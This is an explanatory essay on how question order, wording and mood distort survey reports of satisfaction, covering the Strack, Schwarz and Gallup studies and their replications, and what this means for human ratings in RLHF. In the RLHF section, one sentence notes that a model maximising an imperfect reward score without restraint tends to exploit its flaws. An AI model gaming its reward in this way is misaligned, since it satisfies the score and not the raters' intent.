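# How surrounding questions and prompts distort reports of satisfaction and preference, and what this means for training AI on human feedback

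## What a satisfaction answer measures and how a second question can disturb it

A context effect is a change in a person's answer caused by something other than the subject of the question, such as an earlier question, the wording, the page layout or a passing mood. Survey researchers have run experiments on these effects since at least the 1940s, because much of what social scientists know about satisfaction and opinion comes from asking people. AI developers now depend on the same kind of answer when they train language models on human judgements of which of two outputs is better.

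Suppose a telephone interviewer asks a woman whether she approves of the president's performance, and she says no. The interviewer then asks her to rate her life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for her, to 10, the best possible, and she says 6. If the ladder question had come first, she might have said 7, even though her life would be the same. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) reports a similar effect in national averages. In early 2009, Gallup asked a random half of its American respondents political questions before the ladder question, and that half rated their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower than the other half.

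Her answer of 6 is the report. The true preference is whatever the ladder question is meant to measure, here her own overall view of her life. Reports that shift with context can still be useful, since an answer can carry a good deal of information and some distortion at once. Nor do the shifts prove that nothing lies behind the reports. The handbook chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues, against the more sweeping readings of the evidence, that earlier questions may sway a satisfaction judgement while more stable sources of information also feed into it.

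### Four steps from question to answer

In the usual four-step account of how people answer survey questions, the respondent understands the question, recalls relevant material, forms a judgement, and reports it in the form the survey allows. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues gave an early version in *Background Papers* (1984), but warned that people do not always follow this order. For example, someone may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question. Researchers infer the steps from patterns of error and do not observe them directly. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) drew on their own experiments and other people's to argue that context can affect each step.

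Earlier questions most easily change how people understand a question when its topic is obscure. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, a little-known measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% were in favour and most said they did not know. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% were in favour, presumably because they thought the bill was meant to reduce inflation. In another experiment, on a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made the issue clear.

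On familiar topics, the distortion begins when people recall what they believe. In the few seconds a survey allows, they recall only some of their beliefs about abortion, favoring those that come to mind most easily, which are often the ones related to the last few questions. People who had just answered four questions on women's rights supported legal abortion more than people who had answered four on traditional values, and people who had answered neutral questions fell in between. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected this effect only in people with mixed views, because committed supporters will recall the supporting arguments anyway and committed opponents have none to recall.

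A judgement also needs a standard or a rule, and an earlier question can supply one. *The Perils of Interpreting Age Differences in Attitude Reports* (Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1948 study in which Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether their government should let reporters from Communist countries in to send home the news as they saw it. 36% agreed, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Most respondents wanted Russia to let the Americans in, and after saying so they apparently noticed that the same principle applied to Communist reporters in America.

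Finally, the respondent has to fit the judgement to the options offered, and may edit it in the process. Some people make an answer consistent with one they have just given. A moderate who has given several answers on one side of an issue may instead choose the opposite side for once, to avoid looking partisan.

Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still finds the scheme productive but thinks it neglects the social side of an interview and motivation, including that of people who put in just enough effort to get by. An earlier question may also not affect later answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, varied the order of two questions about political solidarity, set in a German and European context, among 874 members of a German online panel and found no effect on the answers. By 1988, other researchers had already failed to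 reproduce several published context effects, or had reproduced them with the opposite sign.

### Towards the earlier topic or away from it

An earlier question can shift the next answer in either direction. In an assimilation effect, the answer moves towards the earlier topic, so an unpleasant topic lowers the next rating and a pleasant one raises it. In a contrast effect, the answer moves away from the earlier topic, so an unpleasant topic raises the next rating.

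In *Mental Construal Processes*, Schwarz and Bless (2007) explain both assimilation and contrast by how people form judgments. To rate something, a person needs a picture of it and a standard to compare it with. Information included in the picture pulls the rating toward it (assimilation), while information used in the standard pushes the rating away (contrast). They tested this by having people rate their trust in German politicians. Thinking about a politician involved in a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general, because that group includes him, but raised their trust in each particular politician they rated, because the others looked honest by comparison.

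The size of the effect depends on what else people have in mind. When participants also thought of several trustworthy politicians, the scandal affected both kinds of rating less. Schwarz and Bless also cite an election study in which earlier questions had less influence as polling day approached, presumably because voters by then had more information in mind.

Surveys are hard to correct after the fact because an earlier question can push answers in either direction. The woman on the telephone judged her life more harshly because she was irritated with the president. She could instead have compared her life with the state of the country, decided she was doing well, and said 8. Knowing that the earlier question was gloomy therefore doesn't tell us whether her answer is too low or too high, and a correction worked out for one question may go in the wrong direction for the next.

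### A simple model of the measurement

It helps to write the answer as a sum:

report = true preference + effect of context + random error

Random error covers slips, rounding and anything else that varies without a pattern from one answer to the next. We can see only the total in any single answer. Some psychologists doubt that the first term exists as a fixed quantity, because they think people construct their preferences while answering. Even if it does exist, as the model assumes, a good deal can go wrong in measuring it.

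In this invented example, researchers compare life evaluation in two towns. The true average is 7.0 in town A and 6.8 in town B. A gloomy opening question lowers a report by 0.5 points, and random error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 2 points.

| Case | What happens | True averages, A and B | Average reports, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random context | A coin toss gives each person a gloomy opening question (−0.5) or a cheerful one (+0.5) | 7.0 and 6.8 | 7.0 and 6.8 |
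| Constant context | Everyone hears the gloomy question | 7.0 and 6.8 | 6.5 and 6.3 |
| Confounding | Only people in town A hear it | 7.0 and 6.8 | 6.5 and 6.8 |
| Influence | Everyone hears it, and it changes what they think of their lives | 6.5 and 6.3, after the question | 6.5 and 6.3 |

Random context makes individual answers vary slightly more, but a larger sample offsets this. With 100 people in each town, the standard error of the difference between the towns (roughly, its typical error from chance alone) is about 0.29. With 10,000 in each, it is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect the true gap of 0.2 clearly.

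Surveying more people doesn't remove the bias from a constant context. The average just settles more precisely on 6.5 when the truth is 7.0. Under confounding, a larger sample makes matters worse. With 100 people in each town, B's apparent lead of 0.3 is about one standard error, and a careful analyst would call the result inconclusive. With 10,000 in each town, the same lead is more than ten standard errors, and the analyst would confidently conclude that life is better in town B.

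Asking everyone the questions in the same order preserves the difference between two groups only if the order shifts both groups' answers equally. Knäuper and colleagues reanalysed a 1979 Detroit-area survey that asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. When this question came first, 69.1% of people aged 18 to 54 said yes, against 48.6% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of about 20 points. When it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby, which makes not wanting more children look like a weaker reason, the figures were 49.6% and 50.0%. A survey that used only the first order would therefore suggest that older people are much more conservative on this question, while one that used only the second would suggest that age makes no difference. Only 65 people in the sample were 65 or over, so the older group's figures are rough.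 The team's explanation is that an earlier question affects a later answer only if the person still has it in mind. Their laboratory experiments support this, since order mattered for older people with good working memory but not for those with poor working memory.

Influence is harder to handle because it may not be an error. In the table it produces the same reports as constant context, so adding respondents to the same survey would not distinguish the two. A later interview without the gloomy question might, since a change of mind should last after a context effect has faded. Tourangeau and Rasinski accept that some context effects are lasting changes, and they cite Rokeach, who produced long-term shifts in attitudes and behaviour by confronting people with discrepancies among their own values. This makes the question about Communist reporters hard to classify. Someone who says yes after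 thinking about American reporters in Russia may be responding only to the order of the questions, or may have noticed something they had overlooked and will go on believing.

Randomly giving half the respondents one questionnaire and half another measures how much answers differ between two contexts. It does not show which context, if either, leaves the true preference undisturbed. For a question about a person's own life, it is reasonable to treat the version without politics as the undisturbed one. It is much less obvious which order to treat that way in the case of the reporters.

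### Judgements as a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses reports of this kind to train AI models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters, people paid or asked to judge AI outputs, choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores each answer so that differences in score predict which answer raters will choose (usually using the Bradley-Terry model). Raters never state these scores, so the developers have to infer them from the comparisons. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the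 original model, because a model that maximises an imperfect score without restraint tends to exploit its flaws.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in this procedure: that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the judgements of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. In terms of the sum above, the true preference exists, the effect of context is negligible, and the remaining error is random and averages out. They think this is a fair approximation where one answer is plainly better, but doubt it for judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may have no settled view and must still choose.

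Comparisons have one advantage over ladder ratings. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a bad mood that takes half a point off both answers does no harm. But anything that favours one answer distorts the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters have no real preference between an old model and a new one, but pick the answer on the left 55% of the time. If the software shuffles the sides, the new model wins half the comparisons, as it should. If the new model's answers always appear on the left, it wins 55%. With 100,000 comparisons, nobody would attribute that to chance, and the developers would train towards a preference that no rater has.

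Shuffling works only for the parts of the context that developers have thought of. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces more an art than a science and says that researchers have not studied well how subtle interface changes affect raters. Many interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly keep only which answer won when they train the reward model, so a near-tie decided by the layout counts as much as a firm preference.

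Defenders of current practice reply that such deviations are small and average out over many judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that some of the inconsistency depends on the conditions of rating, and that averaging may not remove that part. The two sides disagree about how the context term varies across a dataset. A dataset in which each person judged each item once, under one set of conditions, provides very little evidence about this.

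## Laboratory experiments on question order and mood, and their replications

*The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) starts from two conflicting findings about how a question about marriage affects answers about general happiness. Turner found that married people rated their general happiness higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. Schuman and Presser found that the marriage question lowered the general answer: 52.4% of their married respondents chose "very happy" when the general question came first, but only 38.1% did when it followed the marriage question, even though at least 63% of them were very happy with the marriage itself.

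The working paper appeared as a journal article in 1988. Its experiments, together with others on mood, became the standard evidence that answers to satisfaction questions depend heavily on context.

### Dating, marriage and the rest of life

The team gave 180 first- and second-year students at the University of Illinois a short questionnaire on student issues. One item asked how happy they were with life in general, and another asked how happy they were with their dating. Both used a scale from 1 to 11. Earlier research had found that dating was closely tied to students' general happiness, so it could stand in for marriage.

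A third of the students answered the general question first. Another third answered the dating question first, at the bottom of one page, and the general question at the top of the next. The rest answered in the same order but were first told in an introduction that both questions concerned areas of life that matter for well-being.

Among students who answered the general question first, the correlation between the two answers was .16, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other. The correlation was .55 when the dating question came first, and .26 when the dating question came first under the shared introduction.

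To rule out the possibility that the students had just ticked the same number twice, the team asked another 180 students to write in how many times a month they normally went on a date. The correlation with general happiness was −.12 when the general question came first, .66 when the dating question came first, and .15 with the introduction.

Strack and colleagues explained the rise by arguing that students who have just been thinking about dating use those thoughts to judge life in general. They explained the fall by the ordinary rules of conversation, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice. If a friend asks a man how his wife is and then how his family is, he will probably talk about the children, because he has already talked about his wife. If the friend had first asked about his work, his answer about the family would include her. The introduction made the two survey questions sound like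 parts of one conversation, so students took "life in general" to mean the rest of life.

The same reasoning predicts that people will distinguish between two questions that mean nearly the same thing. At the University of Mannheim, 40 students rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The two answers correlated at .91 when the questions appeared among many others, and at .59 when an introduction presented them as two aspects of well-being. Each group had only 20 students, so these figures are rough.

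In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai extended the work to relationships, with results given in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999). Satisfaction with the relationship and satisfaction with life correlated at .32 when the life question came first and at .67 when it came second. With an introduction linking the questions, the correlation fell to .18. When the researchers explicitly asked people how satisfied they were with aspects of life other than their marriage, it was .20. The similarity of these last two correlations is the study's best evidence for the conversational account, since people who had only seen the introduction answered much like people told to leave their marriage out.

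Some respondents answered questions about work and leisure as well as marriage before rating their lives. Among them, satisfaction with marriage and with life correlated at .46, which fits the idea that each topic matters less when several are in mind. But with groups of about 50, chance could easily produce the gap between .32 and .46.

This account complicates the common practice of putting unrelated items between two questions to stop one affecting the other. According to Strack and colleagues, the unrelated items may hide the connection between the two questions, so that people no longer leave the earlier topic out of their later answer and instead let it dominate.

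### Why the averages did not move

In the dating experiments, question order had no significant effect on average happiness. A higher correlation means that people's answers to the two questions are more closely related, which can happen without any change in the average.

Take four invented students, and suppose we could see how each would answer under both orders.

| Student | Happiness with dating | Life rating, general question first | Life rating, dating question first |
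|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The correlation is 0 with the general question first and 1 with the dating question first. Ana and Ben, who are less happy with their dating, lower their life ratings after thinking about it, while Carla and Dev raise theirs. These changes cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at averages would see no context effect, even though every student's answer changed.

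If a gloomy question instead lowers everyone's rating by half a point, as in the simplest reading of the Gallup result, the average falls but every correlation stays the same.

The two kinds of distortion therefore affect different conclusions. Tracking whether national satisfaction is rising requires a sound average, but research on how much relationships matter to a good life usually relies on correlations, and an order effect like the one in these experiments could make a minor influence on happiness look like the most important one. The experiments also never reproduced the result that had prompted them. Schuman and Presser had seen the share of very happy people fall by 14 percentage points, a change in the level of the answers, whereas Strack and colleagues produced changes in correlation and offered them as an explanation for that fall.

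### The relationship question with 7,460 people

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tried to replicate 28 published findings, including the one from 1991. They had the procedures reviewed and registered before collecting data, and recruited 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each person did about half of the tasks. For the relationship experiment, they randomly varied whether people first rated their relationship or their life as a whole.

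Among the 7,460 people who did this task, the correlation was .38 when the relationship question came first and .44 when it came second. The difference was small and in the opposite direction to the original finding.

Comparing these results properly takes one step of arithmetic. A gap of .10 between two correlations means more near 1 than near 0, because correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample. The statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation evens out the scale:

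z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The difference between two transformed correlations is called q. In the 1991 study, .67 becomes .81 and .32 becomes .33, so q is .48. In the replication, .38 becomes .40 and .44 becomes .47, so q is −.07. The standard error of q depends only on the number of people in the two groups:

√[1 / (n₁ − 3) + 1 / (n₂ − 3)]

That comes to about .21 for two groups of 50 and about .02 for two groups of 3,730.

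| Experiment | People compared | Correlation, general question first | Correlation, specific question first | q, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating, Strack and colleagues | 120 | .16 | .55 | .46 (.09 to .82) |
| Frequency of dating, Strack and colleagues | 120 | −.12 | .66 | .91 (.55 to 1.28) |
| Relationship, Schwarz, Strack and Mai | 100 | .32 | .67 | .48 (.07 to .88) |
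| Relationship, Klein and colleagues, everyone | 7,460 | .44 | .38 | −.07 (−.12 to −.02) |
| Relationship, Klein and colleagues, task done first | 470 | .41 | .41 | .00 (−.18 to .18) |

For the dating experiments, q and its interval follow from the correlations and 60 students in each group.

The interval for the 1991 study is so wide that the true effect could have been almost anywhere from negligible to enormous. With 100 people, q has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant. If the true effect was small, a study of this size could have reached significance only with an estimate several times too large. Journals' preference for significant results is enough to get such overestimates published, without any misconduct.

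The original participants answered the two questions before anything else, while most people in *Many Labs 2* had already worked through other tasks, which could have affected their answers just as an earlier question might. Klein and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 470 people who did the task first, and found a correlation of .41 in both orders. Because this group is small, its results are compatible with a q of up to .18. They are not compatible with the original estimate of .48, although that estimate is so imprecise that the two results are only about two standard errors apart.

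The conversational account could explain the slight reversal in the full sample. If people saw the two questions as belonging together, some may have left their relationship out when they rated the rest of their lives, which would lower the correlation. But the account also predicted a large rise in the original experiment, and it is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change, depending on how connected the questions seem. A null result can't be evidence against it without a separate measure of whether people saw a connection.

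Schimmack and Oishi had reached a similar conclusion in 2005. They combined earlier studies of question order and satisfaction in a meta-analysis and found a small average effect. They also tried to reproduce the large effect and failed. Schimmack later went through the 1999 chapter line by line in *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack’s (1999) “Reports of Subjective Well-Being”*, on his blog, Replication Index. He writes that only two studies in the meta-analysis showed strong effects, and that Strack had worked on both. He also questions the dating-frequency item, because students in steady relationships may not think of themselves as going on dates, so it is unclear why more dates should mean a better life.

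The blog is a polemic by one party to the dispute, but its main statistical point doesn't depend on its tone, and *Many Labs 2* supports that point with much more data. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications, and in November 2026 its entry for the 1991 study, *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, still listed *Many Labs 2* as the only replication.

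No project of comparable size has repeated the dating-frequency experiment, which produced the largest effect in the table. *Many Labs 2* also did not test the shared introduction, so the evidence that people leave out what they have just said still comes from the original small studies.

### Sunny days, rainy days and a found coin

Mood is harder to control than question order. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested whether people judge their satisfaction with life by their current mood. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates wrote vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event. In the other, much better-known experiment, interviewers questioned 84 people on sunny or rainy days.

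*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes how a research assistant telephoned students at the University of Illinois, either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on two rainy days well into a period of low cloud. She asked how satisfied they were with their lives and then how they felt at that moment. Before asking, she either said nothing about the weather, mentioned it in passing, or told them that the study was about it.

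When the caller had not mentioned the weather, students rated their satisfaction with their lives about 1.7 points higher on sunny days, on a ten-point scale. The difference disappeared when she had mentioned it. Schwarz and Strack describe one version in which she pretended to be calling from out of town and casually asked what the weather was like where the student was.

This aside about the weather was meant to separate two explanations. A person in a bad mood may recall more bad things about their life, and those memories would remain after somebody mentioned the rain. Or the person may treat the mood itself as evidence, reasoning roughly that if they feel low, their life can't be going well. In that case, realizing that the rain caused the mood should lead them to discount it. The students seemed to do this, since mentioning the weather raised their satisfaction on rainy days without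 changing the mood they reported at the end of the call.

Schwarz and Strack cite similar results from other experiments. Life satisfaction was higher among people who had just found a dime on a copying machine, and among Germans who had watched their national football team win rather than lose a championship match. In another study they describe, students answered questions either in a pleasant office or in a small, dirty, overheated laboratory with flickering lights and a bad smell. Students in the laboratory were less satisfied with life but more satisfied with their housing, presumably because almost any student room was better than the laboratory.

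Recalling past events could also raise or lower average reported satisfaction. In a 1985 study by Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger, people who listed three good recent events rated their lives at 8.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.1 for people who listed three bad ones. When the events were at least five years old, the pattern reversed. People rated their lives at 7.5 after listing good events and at 8.5 after listing bad ones, which apparently made the present look better.

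But this contrast appeared only when the memory stirred little emotion. In a follow-up, people who wrote a page or two about a past event answered in line with the mood it put them in, with ratings of 9.1 after a good event and 7.9 after a bad one. People who described the event in a few words showed the contrast again, with ratings of 6.8 after a good event and 8.4 after a bad one.

### Weather records and direct tests of mood

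The weather experiment divided 84 people into six groups of about 14, based on two kinds of day and three ways of handling the weather. Simonsohn calculates that individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.69. With that spread, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.64 points, and the difference must reach roughly 1.3 points to be statistically significant. Like the relationship experiment, this design could detect only a very large effect. The effect it found would be larger than the gap of about 1.5 points that other research has estimated between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse.

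Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found that the weather's effect on life satisfaction was close to zero. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no effect in a sample of about a million Americans.

Simonsohn considers whether any of several differences between the Australian survey and the original experiment could explain the result. One difference was that the students answered on days chosen for their contrast with recent weather, while the Australians answered all year round. But the original effect came mostly from low satisfaction on the rainy days, which were several days into a wet spell and so differed little from the recent weather. Lucas and Lawless also checked days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or different from the days before, and found no larger effect.

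The Australians had also answered many other questions first, and may already have attributed their mood to one of those topics. Simonsohn replies that the students had been awake for hours before they were called, and had presumably been judging their classes and friends all day. The Australians' answers also varied slightly less than the students' did, and because the same people took part repeatedly, the analysis could compare each person's answers over time.

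Schwarz's main objection, in a 2013 email to Simonsohn, was that the experiment was about how people attribute their moods, not about weather, and that the large surveys hadn't measured mood. He and Clore turned down invitations to comment within Simonsohn's post, but in 2016 they published a short reply in *Psychological Science* arguing that evaluating a study takes more than looking at its sample size.

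The objection is a fair defence of the theory. If ordinary weather barely changes people's mood, comparing survey answers from sunny and rainy days can't show whether mood changes life ratings. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be right. But the objection makes the experiment's result harder to explain, because its large effect on satisfaction was supposed to come from weather's effect on mood, which other studies have found to be tiny. Anyone who accepts this defence also has to give up the practical warning that many readers took from the study, that a rainy day can spoil a survey.

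A direct test has to change people's moods and then ask about their lives. Yap and colleagues did this in nine tests in 2017 and found that mood had small, inconsistent effects on life satisfaction, much weaker than the early experiments had suggested. These results answer Schwarz's objection more directly than weather records could. Mood could still have a small effect, or a large effect on a person with an unusually strong feeling.

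### Building an answer or retrieving one

Schwarz and Strack brought the experiments together in a model of how people judge their lives. In their view, when people report their satisfaction, they form the judgement on the spot from whatever is accessible at the time, rather than looking up a stable inner state.

People asked about their life as a whole first consult their current mood, because this is much easier than weighing up their career, marriage and health. If the mood is weak or has an obvious outside cause, such as rain, they look for relevant facts instead, stopping when they have recalled enough to feel reasonably sure. These facts then produce assimilation or contrast, as Schwarz and Bless describe.

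When asked about one part of life, such as housing or income, people usually compare it directly with a standard, because the relevant standards are clearer. This would explain why the students in the foul laboratory were less happy with life but happier with their rooms.

Lastly, people may adjust their answers for the listener. People reported higher well-being in face-to-face interviews than on questionnaires they filled in alone, especially when the interviewer was of the opposite sex. They did not report higher well-being when the interviewer was severely disabled, apparently because they were reluctant to tell that interviewer how well their own lives were going.

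The rival view is that most people already have a fairly stable evaluation of their lives and retrieve it when asked. The handbook chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* describes this alongside two ways of working out an answer: systematically reviewing one part of life after another, and relying on whatever comes to mind easily. Someone who retrieves a settled answer has little reason to change it because of the previous question or a coin found on a copying machine. On this view, experimenters can sometimes get people to construct an answer from incidental information, but people don't normally need to.

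The stability of people's answers over time should help decide between these views. Schwarz and Strack report that when researchers ask people the same satisfaction question twice, the answers usually correlate at only about .40, and at no more than .60 even within a single one-hour interview. They take this as evidence that the judgement depends on context. Replication Index replies that random error alone would produce such figures, since a typical single question about oneself has a reliability of roughly .6. Scales that combine several questions, such as the psychologist Ed Diener's Satisfaction with Life Scale, show correlations above .8 when repeated after a month.

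That figure limits how much passing influences can matter. If answers vary by the same amount on both occasions, the correlation between them equals the share of the variation that carries over from one to the other. A correlation of .8 leaves a fifth of the variation for the remaining random error and everything that changed during the month, including mood, weather and real events. An influence as strong as the original weather effect would be hard to reconcile with so small a share.

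But stable answers may still be distorted. If people fill in the same questionnaire in the same order both times, question order can affect their answers in the same way each time, and the correlation will still be high. The correlation of .8 is good evidence against large effects of mood, but much weaker evidence against effects of a context that stays constant.

The two views overlap more than the dispute suggests. Schwarz and Strack accept that some information comes to mind whatever the questionnaire asks, which keeps judgements fairly steady. They expect no order effect for someone going through a divorce, who will think about the marriage whether or not an earlier question mentions it. *Life-satisfaction is a momentary judgment and a stable personality characteristic* (2002) builds on this point. People may form the judgement afresh each time, but they draw on largely the same sources,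 some of which, such as memories of emotional experiences or academic performance, change slowly. Participants who reported using different sources between occasions also tended to change their ratings.

Schimmack uses the concession to criticize the 1991 experiment. A marriage is about as important and familiar as any part of life, so most married people should think of it without a prompt. Schimmack argues on Replication Index that the correlation should therefore have been fairly high in both orders, and that it is hard to see how it could have jumped from .32 to .67. *Many Labs 2* found moderate correlations in both orders, as one would expect if relationships come to mind anyway. These results fit the retrieval view equally well, so they don't show which process people used.

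The order effect should therefore be larger among people who don't already have the topic on their minds. Schwarz and Strack drew this conclusion but had no data to test it. If they are right, an average over all participants could hide a real effect in a minority.

Lucas, who had worked on both the American weather study and the mood tests, made the wider case against the judgement model in a 2018 handbook chapter, *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. He argued that the model's claims of strong context effects rest largely on small experiments whose results larger studies have not reproduced. He and Schimmack have both spent years defending satisfaction measures, so they have a stake in the outcome, as the original researchers do. *Many Labs 2* is useful partly because it came from outside this dispute. It tested 28 findings on many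 topics, and about half of them replicated.

Little evidence now supports the strong form of the judgement model, in which trivial circumstances largely determine how satisfied people say they are. The weaker claim that people construct their answers when asked is still tenable, because people who drew on the same lasting concerns each time would give nearly as stable an answer as if they had recalled a stored one.

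The failed replications also concern an unusually familiar subject. Most adults have thought about their relationships and their lives many times, so they can recall a settled view or form one from settled facts. A rater comparing two chatbot answers for the first time has to form a verdict from whatever comes to mind. The rater may have firm general standards, about accuracy for instance, which would make the judgement more stable. Where the standards are vague, as with tone or tact, the rater is more like Tourangeau and Rasinski's respondents, whose answers about the Monetary Control Bill changed considerably after a few questions about inflation.

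## A national survey that randomised political questions before a life rating

Many of the laboratory effects shrank or disappeared when researchers tested them on more people, but the Gallup effect came from a very large sample. On 2 January 2008 Gallup began telephoning about 1,000 American adults a day and asking them, among other things, to rate their lives on the ladder from 0 to 10. By the end of 2010 it had about a million interviews, which Deaton used to track Americans' well-being through the financial crisis.

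In 2008, an election year, Gallup used the same calls to ask about politics. As it had for decades, it opened the survey with the political questions, so people answered them immediately before the ladder question. Gallup later called these questions fairly innocuous. They covered which party people identified with, whom they would vote for, how likely they were to vote and, in some months, whether they approved of the president.

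### The jump of 6 April 2009

The average rating fell sharply around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and rose briefly when President Obama took office, as might be expected. But its largest move in the three years was a rise on 6 April 2009 that had no apparent cause. The main events that day were an earthquake in Italy, a US defence budget and a country music award. Deaton estimated that income per person would have had to more than double to produce a real improvement of that size. If the graph was right, Americans had more than recovered from the crisis by that spring, even though unemployment was still rising and share prices were far below their pre-crash level.

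The questionnaire had changed on 6 April. Gallup had altered its political questions several times around the election, and the ladder ratings had moved each time. From 6 January 2009, it asked a random half of each day's sample the political questions before the ladder, and began the other half's interviews with the ladder. Those asked about politics rated their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower. On 6 April, Gallup added a transition question for that half after the political ones, asking whether they were satisfied with their personal life today, and most of the gap disappeared.

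| Period | What people heard before the ladder question | Gap between the halves, in rungs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2008 to 5 January 2009 | Everyone: political questions | No comparison possible |
| 6 January to 5 April 2009 | One half: political questions. Other half: nothing | About 0.6 |
| 20 January 2009 only (inauguration) | Nothing in either half | 0.15 |
| 6 April to 17 August 2009 | One half: political questions, then the transition question. Other half: nothing | Under 0.1 |
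| From 18 August 2009 | One half: presidential approval only, then the transition question. Other half: nothing | None detectable |

Chance cannot account for the gap of 0.6. Each half contained about 45,000 people over the 90 days before the transition question. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 rungs, the standard error of the difference is a little over 0.01. Inauguration day provides a further check, because Gallup dropped the political questions from both versions that day. Each half had about 500 people, and the gap shrank to 0.15, which is little more than one standard error for samples of that size.

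### A small economic signal and a large distortion

The gap was about as large as the whole fall in the average rating during 2008. Deaton also compared it with the effect of losing a job. In a conference version of the paper, *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America* (2012), he estimates that unemployed people rate their lives 0.80 of a rung lower than similar people in full-time work. About three-quarters of the population would have to become unemployed to lower the national average by 0.6 of a rung.

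By the same estimates, the recession should have lowered the average life rating only slightly. Unemployment rose from 4.8% in April 2008 to 10.6% in January 2010. If an extra 5.8% of people each rated their lives 0.80 of a rung lower, the average would fall by less than 0.05 of a rung. Employee compensation fell by 4.4% over five months, which would lower the average by another 0.02 at Deaton's estimate for income (0.425 of a rung for each unit of its natural logarithm). The effect of the political questions was roughly nine times these two effects combined.

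This sum leaves out people who kept their jobs but were frightened, and they may explain why ratings fell so far in 2008. *Comment on "The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America"* (McFadden, 2012) suggests that the failure of Lehman Brothers made a depression seem possible even to people with no money at immediate risk. It compares the swings in life ratings to bubbles in share prices, driven by changing beliefs about the future and by other people's reactions. Such fear isn't a context effect if the ladder is meant to capture how people see their prospects. But because of it, a fall in the average can reflect a real change in people's evaluations and still be a poor guide to their economic circumstances.

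### How a change of questionnaire passed for a recovery

This was confounding, as in the example of the two towns, except that Deaton was comparing dates. The questions before the ladder changed between dates, so average ratings would have risen when Gallup neutralised the political questions even if people's feelings had not changed.

Gallup was lucky that the change was abrupt, because an analyst who sees an average jump on a single date will look for something that happened on that date. If the company had phased out the political questions over a year, the average would have risen gradually, as one would expect after a financial crisis, and perhaps nobody would have questioned it.

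The evidence for the transition question is better than an ordinary before-and-after comparison. The gap between the two halves closed on 6 April, whereas good news that day would have raised the ratings of both. Any explanation that leaves out the transition question would have to assume that political questions happened to stop bothering people on the same day.

According to the World Happiness Report (2013), the question removed over 80% of the effect. But someone who has just been asked about their personal life may give too much weight to family and relationships when rating life as a whole. Comparing averages might not reveal this, because some people's ratings could rise while others' fall by the same amount, as in the dating experiments.

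### Sixteen questions later

The political questions also affected answers much later in the interview. About 16 questions, mostly on health, separated the ladder from a question about whether people were satisfied with their standard of living. Between the inauguration and the introduction of the transition question, people who had heard the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied, a difference of more than ten standard errors. They were also more pessimistic about whether their standard of living was improving. Deaton cites an earlier experiment by Bishop in which an order effect persisted through as many as 101 intervening questions.

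People may still have been thinking about politics after 16 questions about other things. Or the distorted ladder rating may have influenced later answers, since someone who has just placed their life on rung 6 instead of rung 7 may want those answers to agree with it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who heard the political questions also answered the ladder question straight afterwards.

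Gallup also asked about feelings on the previous day. The share of people reporting a lot of stress was 1.7 percentage points higher after the political questions, and the shares reporting anger and worry were each 0.6 points higher, though the result for worry was barely significant. Happiness, enjoyment and smiling did not change.

These effects are small, but unlike a lower life rating, they can't reflect a real change caused by the question. A question asked on Tuesday can't have made anyone more stressed on Monday, so the extra reported stress must come from how people remembered or described the day before.

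### Reconstructing the 2008 ratings

For data from 6 January 2009 onwards, Deaton could discard the half of respondents who had heard the political questions. In 2008 everyone had heard them, so he had to estimate what people would have said otherwise. He stresses that every method of doing this requires assumptions.

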